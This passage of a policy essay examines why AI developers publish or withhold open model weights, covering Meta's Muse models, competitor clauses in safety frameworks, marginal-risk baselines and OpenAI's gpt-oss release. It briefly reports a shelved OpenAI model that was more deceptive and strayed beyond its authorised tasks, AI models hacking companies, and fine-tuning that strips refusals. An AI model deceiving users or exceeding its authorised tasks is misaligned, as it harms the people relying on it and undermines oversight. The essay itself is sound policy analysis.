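Meta's commercial situation had also changed. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* reports that Llama had underwhelmed Silicon Valley, and that Meta had set up a new laboratory and begun to favour models it could keep private and charge for. The July statement was about superintelligence, which Meta didn't have, and it didn't mention any model failing a test. Zuckerberg may have been sincerely worried about future models, but the statement gives no evidence that a safety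 finding had changed Meta's plans for any existing one.

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, as a closed model in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in AI. According to *Life After Llama*, the model led on some health and image benchmarks but lagged in coding and in carrying out tasks on its own. Meta had published the weights of its best models when they trailed closed rivals, but it withheld those of Muse Spark, which also trailed in important ways. It is therefore hard to attribute the change to Meta becoming more cautious after overtaking its rivals.

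The safety concern was nevertheless real. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, found that without safeguards the model probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's rules allowed the launch only if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. Those systems need Meta's servers, so they would not have protected downloaded copies.

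Muse Spark refused 98% of one set of biological requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If good safeguards led to open weights, this result might make Muse Spark a strong candidate. But Meta measured those refusals on its hosted system, not after further training, so the weights might still have been too dangerous to publish.

Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that people trying to make a weapon usually struggle with. The best of the three scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on biological tasks (56.3 against 50.0) and the same on practical execution (92.0). Muse Spark scored higher on chemical tasks (66.7 against 53.3). People who wanted such help could therefore already download much of it, which weakens the safety case for keeping Muse Spark closed but doesn't eliminate it.

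The timing also fits poorly with a purely safety-based explanation. On 6 April, two days before the launch, Axios reported that Meta planned to open versions of its next models. Axios described the plan as a hedge in which Meta would be open enough to win over developers but stay closed where it thought its biggest models gave it an advantage. China's Alibaba had recently made a similar choice. Meta may have had encouraging test results by then, but its decision to open some later version evidently came before it published its safety report on the first.

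### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg explained why in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and argues against letting a few institutions control superintelligence. Safety, which he had given in 2025 as a reason for caution about open release, was now his reason for spreading AI widely.

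Analysts offered commercial reasons for Meta's open release. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that wanted control over their models. Nolan suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) gave the simpler explanation that Meta could resume open releases now that its new laboratory was up and running. These are outsiders' interpretations, and none is based on records of Meta's discussions. Openness also had a commercial drawback. Meta offers developers a tier of its paid service that collects their requests and the model's answers for training, but it gets no such data from people who run downloaded weights, as Futurum Group points out.

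Meta seems to have had less safety evidence for Glimmer than for Muse Spark. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". It gives the same rating for cyber attacks and loss of control, but marks both as inferred. Inferring those ratings may be reasonable for a small model derived from a larger one that Meta had already tested, but it suggests Meta saw little chance that a test result would stop the release.

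Muse Spark 1.2 is the nearest thing to licensing in Meta's record. Meta first offered this capable model only as a hosted service, then published its weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that the model had received additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that it met the thresholds the company's framework requires for release. The original version might have failed to meet those thresholds and the extra training might have let it pass, in which case the safeguard led to the release.

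The order of events makes this less likely. Meta had promised the weights in August, when Ars Technica reported that they would arrive within a few weeks. They took more than nine weeks. The extra training may have caused the delay, but Meta was also adapting the model to run on a pair of Apple desktop computers. Meta also made the promise after recent incidents in which AI models, including at least one of its own, had hacked other companies, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the August announcements.

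Meta already had rules in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. The October announcement instead cites the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds may have changed since April. Meta made the 816-billion-parameter model available for download before publishing the full evaluation report, which it said would follow.

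The added training would also be unlikely to last. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that the release came with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the same tools make it easier to train safeguards away. Meta's announcement reports strong safeguards in the risk categories the company measured, but doesn't claim that they resist tampering.

A commercial explanation fits the timing better. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market. By mid-October, the company had released Muse Spark 1.3 and a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Meta had therefore already replaced Muse Spark 1.2 when it released the weights under a licence that limits commercial use.

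Wang said Meta kept Muse Wonder closed because, for reasons of security and performance, it generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. As Kitson reports it, this rule depends on where a model ranks among Meta's own products. Meta could therefore improve Muse Wonder's safeguards without changing its rank, which would fall if Meta built a better closed model. Rank can be a proxy for risk, because a company's newest model is often its most dangerous. But Llama 3.1 was Meta's most advanced model in 2024, and Meta released its weights.

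Zuckerberg's public statements that autumn were not quite as inconsistent as they sound. In The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised laboratories that train advanced models and don't release them at all. Someone can hold that view and still think it acceptable to offer a model only through an app. Readers therefore can't infer Meta's policy on weights from its general arguments for wide access.

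### Google and Nvidia

Google publishes the Gemma family of open-weight models while keeping its strongest Gemini models closed. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said that it matched the amount of testing to a model's abilities. Because Gemma 3 had improved at science, Google ran extra tests of whether it could help someone make harmful substances, which indicated a low risk. Google was therefore basing its safety claim on the model's limited capability. It had already published two generations of Gemma, so it had probably intended to publish this one too, although an alarming result might have stopped it.

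Releasing Gemma also makes commercial sense for Google, because small free models can introduce developers to its tools and cloud services without replacing the larger models it sells.

Nvidia has a stronger reason to publish, because it sells the processors that most AI models run on, and each company that adopts a free model may buy more of them. Nvidia has released the weights of its Nemotron models and much of their training data. In its 2025 model cards, it describes the models as ready for commercial use, and asks developers to make sure that a model suits their industry and to deal with unforeseen misuse themselves.

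Companies that depend more on selling access to their models tend to publish fewer of them, which suggests that business strategy matters. Nvidia, which earns little from selling access, publishes freely. Google and Meta publish some models and sell access to better ones. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on selling access and generally keep their best models closed. But the companies that sell access also tend to have the most capable models, which are the most dangerous to publish, so safety concerns would lead to much the same pattern. Meta's record is better evidence for the business view because its policy changed more than once, and each change suited its business at the time.

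The business explanation can become too flexible. If a company that releases weights must want adoption and one that withholds them must want revenue, no decision could count against this explanation. A fair test needs a case in which a company gave up something valuable because of a safety result.

### When a safety result stops a product

One such case came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

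Delaying a leading product in such a competitive market is expensive, so this is good evidence that safety results can stop a release. But the developer also had a business reason to delay, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and customers who gave it access to their files or accounts would soon complain.

The same thing might not happen with open weights. A developer has more reason to stop an open release because it can't be undone, and stopping loses less revenue if the company was going to give the model away. But someone else runs the downloaded model, so its misbehavior may harm the developer less. The relevant tests also differ. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved when no one had tampered with it, and a model could pass OpenAI's alignment tests and still be dangerous after someone retrained it.

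Bad safety results may stop a company from releasing open weights, but whether a better safeguard leads to a release depends on whether the company already wanted one.

| Does the company want to publish the weights? | Safety result | Decision now | Decision if a better safeguard fixes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | Publish | Publish |
| Yes | Bad | Withhold | Publish |
| No | Good | Withhold | Withhold |
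| No | Bad | Withhold | Withhold |

The safeguard changes the decision in only one of the four cases, so a bad safety result can stop an open release, but a good one isn't enough to bring one about. A company may be willing to cancel an open release over a bad result and still never have to, because the models it wants to publish are weak enough to pass and it wants to sell the ones that might fail.

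Hosted and open models differ most in their business incentives. A company almost always wants to sell its best model, so when a safety problem is holding that model back, solving the problem leads to a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the model passed tests that its predecessor had failed, the improvement probably made the release possible. The same improvement would not lead OpenAI to publish the weights, because the company would still want to charge for access.

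Even a company that wants to publish a model's weights may react more strongly to alarming safety results than to reassuring ones. If tests find a specific danger, executives might cancel the release because people could later blame them for ignoring it. They might still hesitate after a reassuring result, since the tests could have missed something.

Meta seems to have wanted to publish Glimmer, one of its recent models, which apparently passed its safety tests. It seems not to have wanted to publish Muse Wonder, whatever the tests found. Muse Spark Open may have passed from the start or only after extra safety training. Its rating before that training would help show which, especially if Meta had also tested how dangerous the model became when trained for harmful use.

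When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta's decision may provide another test of the business explanation, which will look more plausible if Meta publishes the weights as soon as a stronger closed model replaces this one, with no new safeguard. If Meta instead keeps the outdated model closed because of a specific danger, and publishes it only after finding a way to reduce that danger, the business explanation will look less plausible.

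## The view that rivals' models set the standard

A developer can take safety seriously and still publish a dangerous model, on the grounds that people can already download one just as dangerous. In this view, safety findings affect releases only through comparison with models other companies have published. The developer asks how much risk its model would add to what is already available, and keeps the weights private only if the model is well ahead of those models.

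If this view is right, durable safeguards may matter less than they seem to. A developer might release its model with or without a safeguard if rivals have already published equally capable models without safeguards, but might otherwise refuse to release it until it had a very good one.

Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling by comparing it with rivals' models, and OpenAI did the same for gpt-oss. DeepSeek's December policy also measures a model against the frontier. Meta's record fits this view less well, because it kept Muse Spark closed even though the model compared fairly favourably with open models. Meta might still require such a comparison before releasing any weights.

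### Choosing a baseline

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that assessors should compare an open model's risk with that of its substitutes, as Commey recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). These can include search engines, textbooks and human experts as well as other AI models.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two main baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and might assume only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

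In an invented example, 100 amateurs attempt a hazardous laboratory procedure. Five succeed with textbooks and a search engine (the pre-AI baseline), 20 with the best open model already available (the post-AI baseline), and 22 with a new model. The new model adds 17 successes to the pre-AI baseline but only two to the post-AI baseline. A company that tolerates up to ten extra successes would therefore withhold the model if it used the pre-AI baseline and publish it if it used the post-AI one.

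Stating added risk as a percentage can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The two extra successes in the example are a 10% increase, but so is a rise from 20 to 22 in a million.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, sees drawbacks in both baselines. A fixed historical standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also leaves out changes in the threats, some of which have nothing to do with AI. A comparison with current models includes those changes but may let risk grow through many small additions.

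A company can use both a fixed baseline and rivals' models. Anthropic's current threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons uses as its baseline what a team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so other companies' newer models don't make Anthropic's look less dangerous. Those newer models can still affect what Anthropic does once one of its own models has crossed the threshold.

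### Competitor clauses in company policies

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation. Most of this wording dates from October 2024 to April 2025. The table gives the latest wording for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the October 2025 wording for the others.

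| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer's highly capable system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires for that kind of risk |
| Anthropic | Other developers' models and safeguards | Whether Anthropic considers it justified to go ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | How well Google protects the weights |
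| Meta | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models | How dangerous Microsoft judges the model to be |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |

In its section on marginal risk, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that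 the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, or was about to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, no longer includes that clause.

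Under the new policy, Anthropic may still argue that its models add little to risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If it relies partly on this argument while judging the industry's total risk to be high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to approve it.

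These rules make the argument harder to use quietly. But Anthropic has given up its commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its stated reason is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this hasn't happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

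Most of the clauses concern safeguards in general, but Google's mentions open release directly. It allows Google to adjust the security it recommends for a model's weights if comparable public models have weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Strict security achieves little if anyone can download an equivalent model, and even less if the company intends to publish the weights itself.

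Meta's 2025 wording was the most permissive. A model reached the critical level only if a specified catastrophe would not happen without that model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one, even though a world with neither would be safer. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice. Meta now cites a newer framework, so this wording may no longer apply.

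A competitor clause could let a company publish a model's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. Suppose a company's rules require strong safeguards for a model that could help with biological weapons, and the company can meet that requirement only with controls on its own servers. It might be able to publish the weights if it had a safeguard that survives tampering, or if a rival's release allowed it to lower the requirement. OpenAI's version is harder to use this way because OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were more protective than the rival's. That comparison may mean very little if users can easily remove both.

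### Who gains from a release

People differ greatly in how easily they can find a substitute. Commey separates three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; defenders, such as independent software maintainers and organisations with small security budgets; and opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights, train its own model on the closed model's answers, or use a comparable foreign release, but many defenders can't do these things.

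Suppose that the developer keeps the weights private, and that each group finds an adequate substitute at a steady rate of λ per year. The chance that a member of the group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt). If the model gives its user a capability worth q, immediate release adds an expected

q × e^(−λt)

to what that user would have had at time t. People who would have found a substitute by then gain nothing from the release, as of that date. The table applies the formula to Commey's illustrative rates, which aren't measurements.

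| Group | Rate per year (λ) | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release after 1 year | Added after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.06q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.12q |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly q | Nearly q |

With these figures, defenders lose more capability than sophisticated adversaries do when the weights are withheld. This assumes the model is equally useful to both. Commey's own illustrative values make it somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), which brings the losses after one year closer together, at 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries. If defenders found substitutes much faster than adversaries did, at rates of 1.5 and 0.2 a year, release would give adversaries about 3.7 times as much capability as defenders.

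Each rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes. In an invented breakdown, an adversary's 0.95 might consist of 0.20 for theft, 0.30 for copying a hosted model through its answers, and 0.45 for foreign releases. A developer that made theft impossible would cut the total to 0.75, and withholding the weights would then deny the adversary 0.47q after a year instead of 0.39q. Better security makes withholding more effective, but not by much if foreign developers keep publishing strong models.

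The figures for opportunists are the main reason for caution about release. Opportunists can't steal weights or train a model, so a release gives them almost all of the capability at once. But that assumes they don't already have a comparable open model. If a rival has published one with weak safeguards, opportunists can download it, and a second model may add little. Rivals' releases could therefore reduce the added risk from opportunists more than the added risk from states, which had other ways to get the capability. Commey's formula doesn't capture this well, because it assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and at a steady rate, whereas a single open release becomes available to every group on the same day.

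However, not everyone can run the models they download. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI processors. A smaller model with the same dangerous abilities would add a good deal of risk even after K3's release, because many more people could run it.

### Why removable safeguards still count

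A safeguard that an expert can remove may still stop someone who doesn't know how, or who gives up when the model refuses. Commey therefore assumes that safeguards on an open model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but don't reduce the capability that sophisticated adversaries gain. Commey also assumes that they make the model 13% less useful for defensive work, because refusals sometimes interfere with legitimate tasks.

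Commey uses such assumptions to compare four policies by their benefits minus their harms, in arbitrary units where higher is better. Open release scores −1.11 with removable safeguards and −1.96 with minimal restrictions, while keeping the model permanently on the developer's servers scores −1.46. In this example, open release is better for society than permanent restriction only with the safeguards. The safeguarded release scores higher than the minimally restricted one partly because Commey assigns a larger one-time loss to releasing an unrestricted model.

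Giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it about 1.7 years later scores best, at −1.07. This helps only if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. With Commey's illustrative rates, they have about a 72% chance of doing so. If defenders worked at a fifth of that speed and adversaries found substitutes about four times as fast, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time. Strong open models from rivals therefore weaken the case for staged release as well as the case for withholding.

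Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded open release came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, restricted access in 18% and minimally restricted release in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, restricted access came out best almost as often as safeguarded open release (32% against 33%).

The 62% figure is probably the weakest part of the argument for removable safeguards. The safeguards would deter much less misuse once somebody had reposted a version without them and it had become well known. They might still deter some, because some people would use the original if they found it first. Nobody seems to have measured how large this remaining effect is.

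### When a safeguard changes the decision

A developer may give harm less weight than society would, because much of it falls on other people. In the following invented example, a developer gains 5 from releasing a model and counts half of the harm the release adds. A new safeguard would remove 60% of the added harm.

| Harm the release would add | Developer's result without the safeguard | Result with the safeguard | Effect on the decision |
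|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 4 = +1 | The developer releases only with the safeguard |
| 4, because rivals have published similar models | 5 − 2 = +3 | 5 − 0.8 = +4.2 | The developer releases either way |
| 100 | 5 − 50 = −45 | 5 − 20 = −15 | The developer withholds either way |

Release is worthwhile if the added harm is below 10 without the safeguard, or below 25 with it. The safeguard therefore changes the decision only when the added harm is between 10 and 25. At 20, for example, release is worthwhile only with the safeguard. If rivals then publish models that reduce the added harm to 4, release is worthwhile either way.

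Rivals' releases can also make a safeguard decide whether a developer releases its model. If the developer's model would have added 100 units of harm, the safeguard alone wouldn't have been enough to allow release. If a rival's model then cut the added harm to 20, the developer would release with the safeguard but not without it. Strong Chinese models probably do make safeguards irrelevant to American release decisions for models at or below the level of the best open ones, but a company with a model somewhat ahead of that level might still need a safeguard before it would publish.

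The example also shows why spending on safeguards is poor evidence that they decide releases. When the added harm is 20, the developer would withhold the model without the safeguard and get nothing, but would release it with the safeguard and get 1. When the added harm is 4, it would release the model either way, getting 3 without the safeguard and 4.2 with it. It would therefore pay slightly more for a safeguard that doesn't change its decision (1.2) than for one that does (1).

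A developer can also make a release that society would be better off without. The safeguard cuts the harm added by a release from 20 units to 8, and the developer gains 5. The developer releases the weights because it counts only 4 of the 8 units of harm. Users may gain enough to make up the difference, but the developer's decision doesn't depend on that. If it counted all of the harm, it would have a net loss of 3 and would keep the weights private even with the safeguard.

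### How small additions add up

If developers judge each new model against rivals' models, a series of releases that each add little risk can raise total risk a great deal. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 amateurs succeeded with the best existing open model. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may add no more than two successes to the best one available. Five developers that each publish twice a year could raise the number from 20 to 40 in a year without breaking the rule. A limit of ten above the pre-AI figure of five would have ruled out all of those releases.

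*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected, a process the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". The rule is also easy to game. A developer whose new model would add six successes could first publish two weaker versions, each adding two, so that the full model adds only two more. This works only if the developer's own earlier models count towards the baseline, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies as unsettled.

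A rise in the baseline set by existing models is harder to reverse when the weights are open. The baseline can fall when a company withdraws a hosted model, but copies of a downloaded model remain available, so one careless release can justify similar ones for years.

Using rivals' models as the standard is riskier if developers count models that rivals are only expected to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Two companies could each release a model's weights because it expected the other to, even though neither would have gone first.

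Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to keep standards up. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so the requirement gets stricter as trains get safer. If a new AI model is instead compared with the most dangerous model available, the requirement loosens as models get more dangerous.

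The main reply is that withholding a model doesn't undo rivals' releases. Once 40 of 100 amateurs can succeed with a rival's model, withholding a similar one doesn't bring the number back to 20. It may only deprive defenders and ordinary users of a better product. Commey similarly argues that when a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model from everyone reduces defenders' capabilities but not the state's.

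This reply works better for a model that only matches existing ones than for one that slightly exceeds them. It also assumes that a release has no effect on later releases. Other developers can build on published weights or feel pressure to catch up, and a test of how much one model helps an attacker doesn't measure either effect. A developer could reduce the problem by also setting a limit on total risk, measured from a fixed date. But if other companies' models pushed the total to that limit, it isn't obvious what a single developer could do beyond withholding its own model.

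### Misjudged rivals and growing numbers of users

A company that relies on a competitor clause has to know what the competitor has built. According to Williams and colleagues, the company must judge whether the other model is dangerous enough, whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would raise total risk. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

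The comparison is easier when the rival's model is open. A developer can download the weights, run the same tests on both models and train both for harmful use, without guessing at hidden filters. The objection that developers may misjudge rivals' models is therefore weaker for open models than for closed ones, but a company that wants to publish still has a reason to test its rival's model more persistently than its own.

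Models with similar scores can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker. One model might match another at finding software flaws but be much worse at carrying out an attack from start to finish. Models also differ in cost. Commey reports estimates by the UK AI Security Institute that the same amount of AI use in a simulated cyber attack would cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but far cheaper to run could still add considerable risk.

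Some people who would never have used the old model will use the new one. Williams and colleagues point out that a terrorist may not know which model is the most helpful, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. A well-known American company could therefore add risk by publishing a model that was no more dangerous than an obscure one already available.

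Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, also tend to grow with the number of users. But a new model can reduce them if it is safer and mostly attracts people who already use a less safe one. In an invented example, a rival's model has 10 million users and causes one serious accident a year per million users. A new model causes half as many per user and attracts 6 million people. If 4 million of them come from the rival and the rest are new to AI, total accidents fall from 10 to 9 a year. If only 2 million come from the rival, accidents rise to 11. A developer can't predict the change in accidents from a safety test alone, because it also depends on where the new model's users come from.

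Pointing to rivals' models is a weaker argument when the risk is loss of control, because each additional model can add to the danger. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster on its own, two such models have a chance of nearly 2%, and ten have a chance of almost 10%, assuming their failures are independent. The total could be lower if the models share the same flaws, or higher if they make each other more dangerous.

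### Whether companies can still cooperate

A rule that lets companies match their rivals gives the least careful company a great deal of influence. A single company that abandons a safety practice can give every other company a reason to do the same, and Williams and colleagues warn that this could happen suddenly. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

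They also suggest that courts may not accept the excuse. In their analogy, a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems hold all the operators liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together. A developer of one of several equally dangerous models could face the same argument for liability, particularly if it had once recognised the risk and then weakened its safeguards.

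The usual defence of competitor clauses is that promises without them may not last. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's commentary on the company's 2026 rewrite, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem plausible. A rule doesn't protect anyone if the company drops it at the first sign of competition, but announcing the conditions for dropping it shows competitors how to make that happen.

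Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall efforts and to delay its own models until it can do so. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make such a case itself. These commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

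Anthropic also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back in a competitive market. It counts against the idea that rivals set the standard only if rivals already offered models as dangerous as those Anthropic held back. If Anthropic's unreleased models were well ahead, releasing them would have added a lot of risk whichever baseline was used.

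## How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented decision to publish a model's weights. Sam Altman, the chief executive, discussed his reasons in public for months. OpenAI published the tests it used to estimate the most harm others could do with the model, and an outside organisation that reviewed those tests described what OpenAI had and hadn't asked it to judge. If a safety claim has ever led a developer to publish weights, there should be some evidence of it in this case.

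### From the first proposal to the release

OpenAI had considered releasing an open model years earlier. In October 2022 Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3, small enough for consumer hardware, before Stability AI or another company did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced the email after it came out in the Musk v. Altman court case. But OpenAI released no such model at the time, so the wish to discourage competitors can't have been enough by itself.

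The idea of releasing weights came up again in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model. On 31 January, a Reddit user asked Altman about it. In his reply, quoted in Willison (2025), Altman said that OpenAI was discussing it and that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) links the remark to the "DeepSeek shock".

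Two months later, on 31 March, Altman promised an open-weight model with reasoning abilities "in the coming months", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought DeepSeek was only part of the reason. Business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed.

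Altman said that before releasing the model, OpenAI would evaluate it under its Preparedness Framework and do extra work because people would modify it after release, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*.

OpenAI then delayed the release twice. It had planned to publish the model in June, but Altman postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", as quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. That sounds like a chance to improve the model and has no obvious connection with safety.

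The second delay was explicitly about safety. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, Altman said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and didn't know how long this would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal but said "this one can't be deprecated".

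OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, 25 days after that announcement, and gave two kinds of reason the same day. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentioned that the results of the safety tests had informed the decision. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) made a political case without mentioning the tests. It described AI models as a form of soft power, argued that open weights would encourage undecided countries to build on American technology, and noted that the White House's AI Action Plan favoured open weights.

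Later that month Altman told reporters that if OpenAI hadn't acted, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open-source models. Windows Central quotes him as saying that this wasn't the only factor in the decision, but it "loomed large". NDTV names DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the models he had in mind.

The release also cost OpenAI fairly little commercially. The larger gpt-oss model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models, and in the announcement OpenAI directed customers who wanted to work with images or sound to its paid service. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself.

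### Training the model to do harm

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers played the part of an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. The researchers called the method malicious fine-tuning and applied it to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

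OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another to solve hacking exercises. It didn't try to maximise the model's ability to improve AI systems, the third danger that OpenAI's framework tracks, because it judged gpt-oss to be far from the threshold.

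The relevant threshold was "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had already placed below High, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines results from the paper with human scores from the model card.

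| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
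| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

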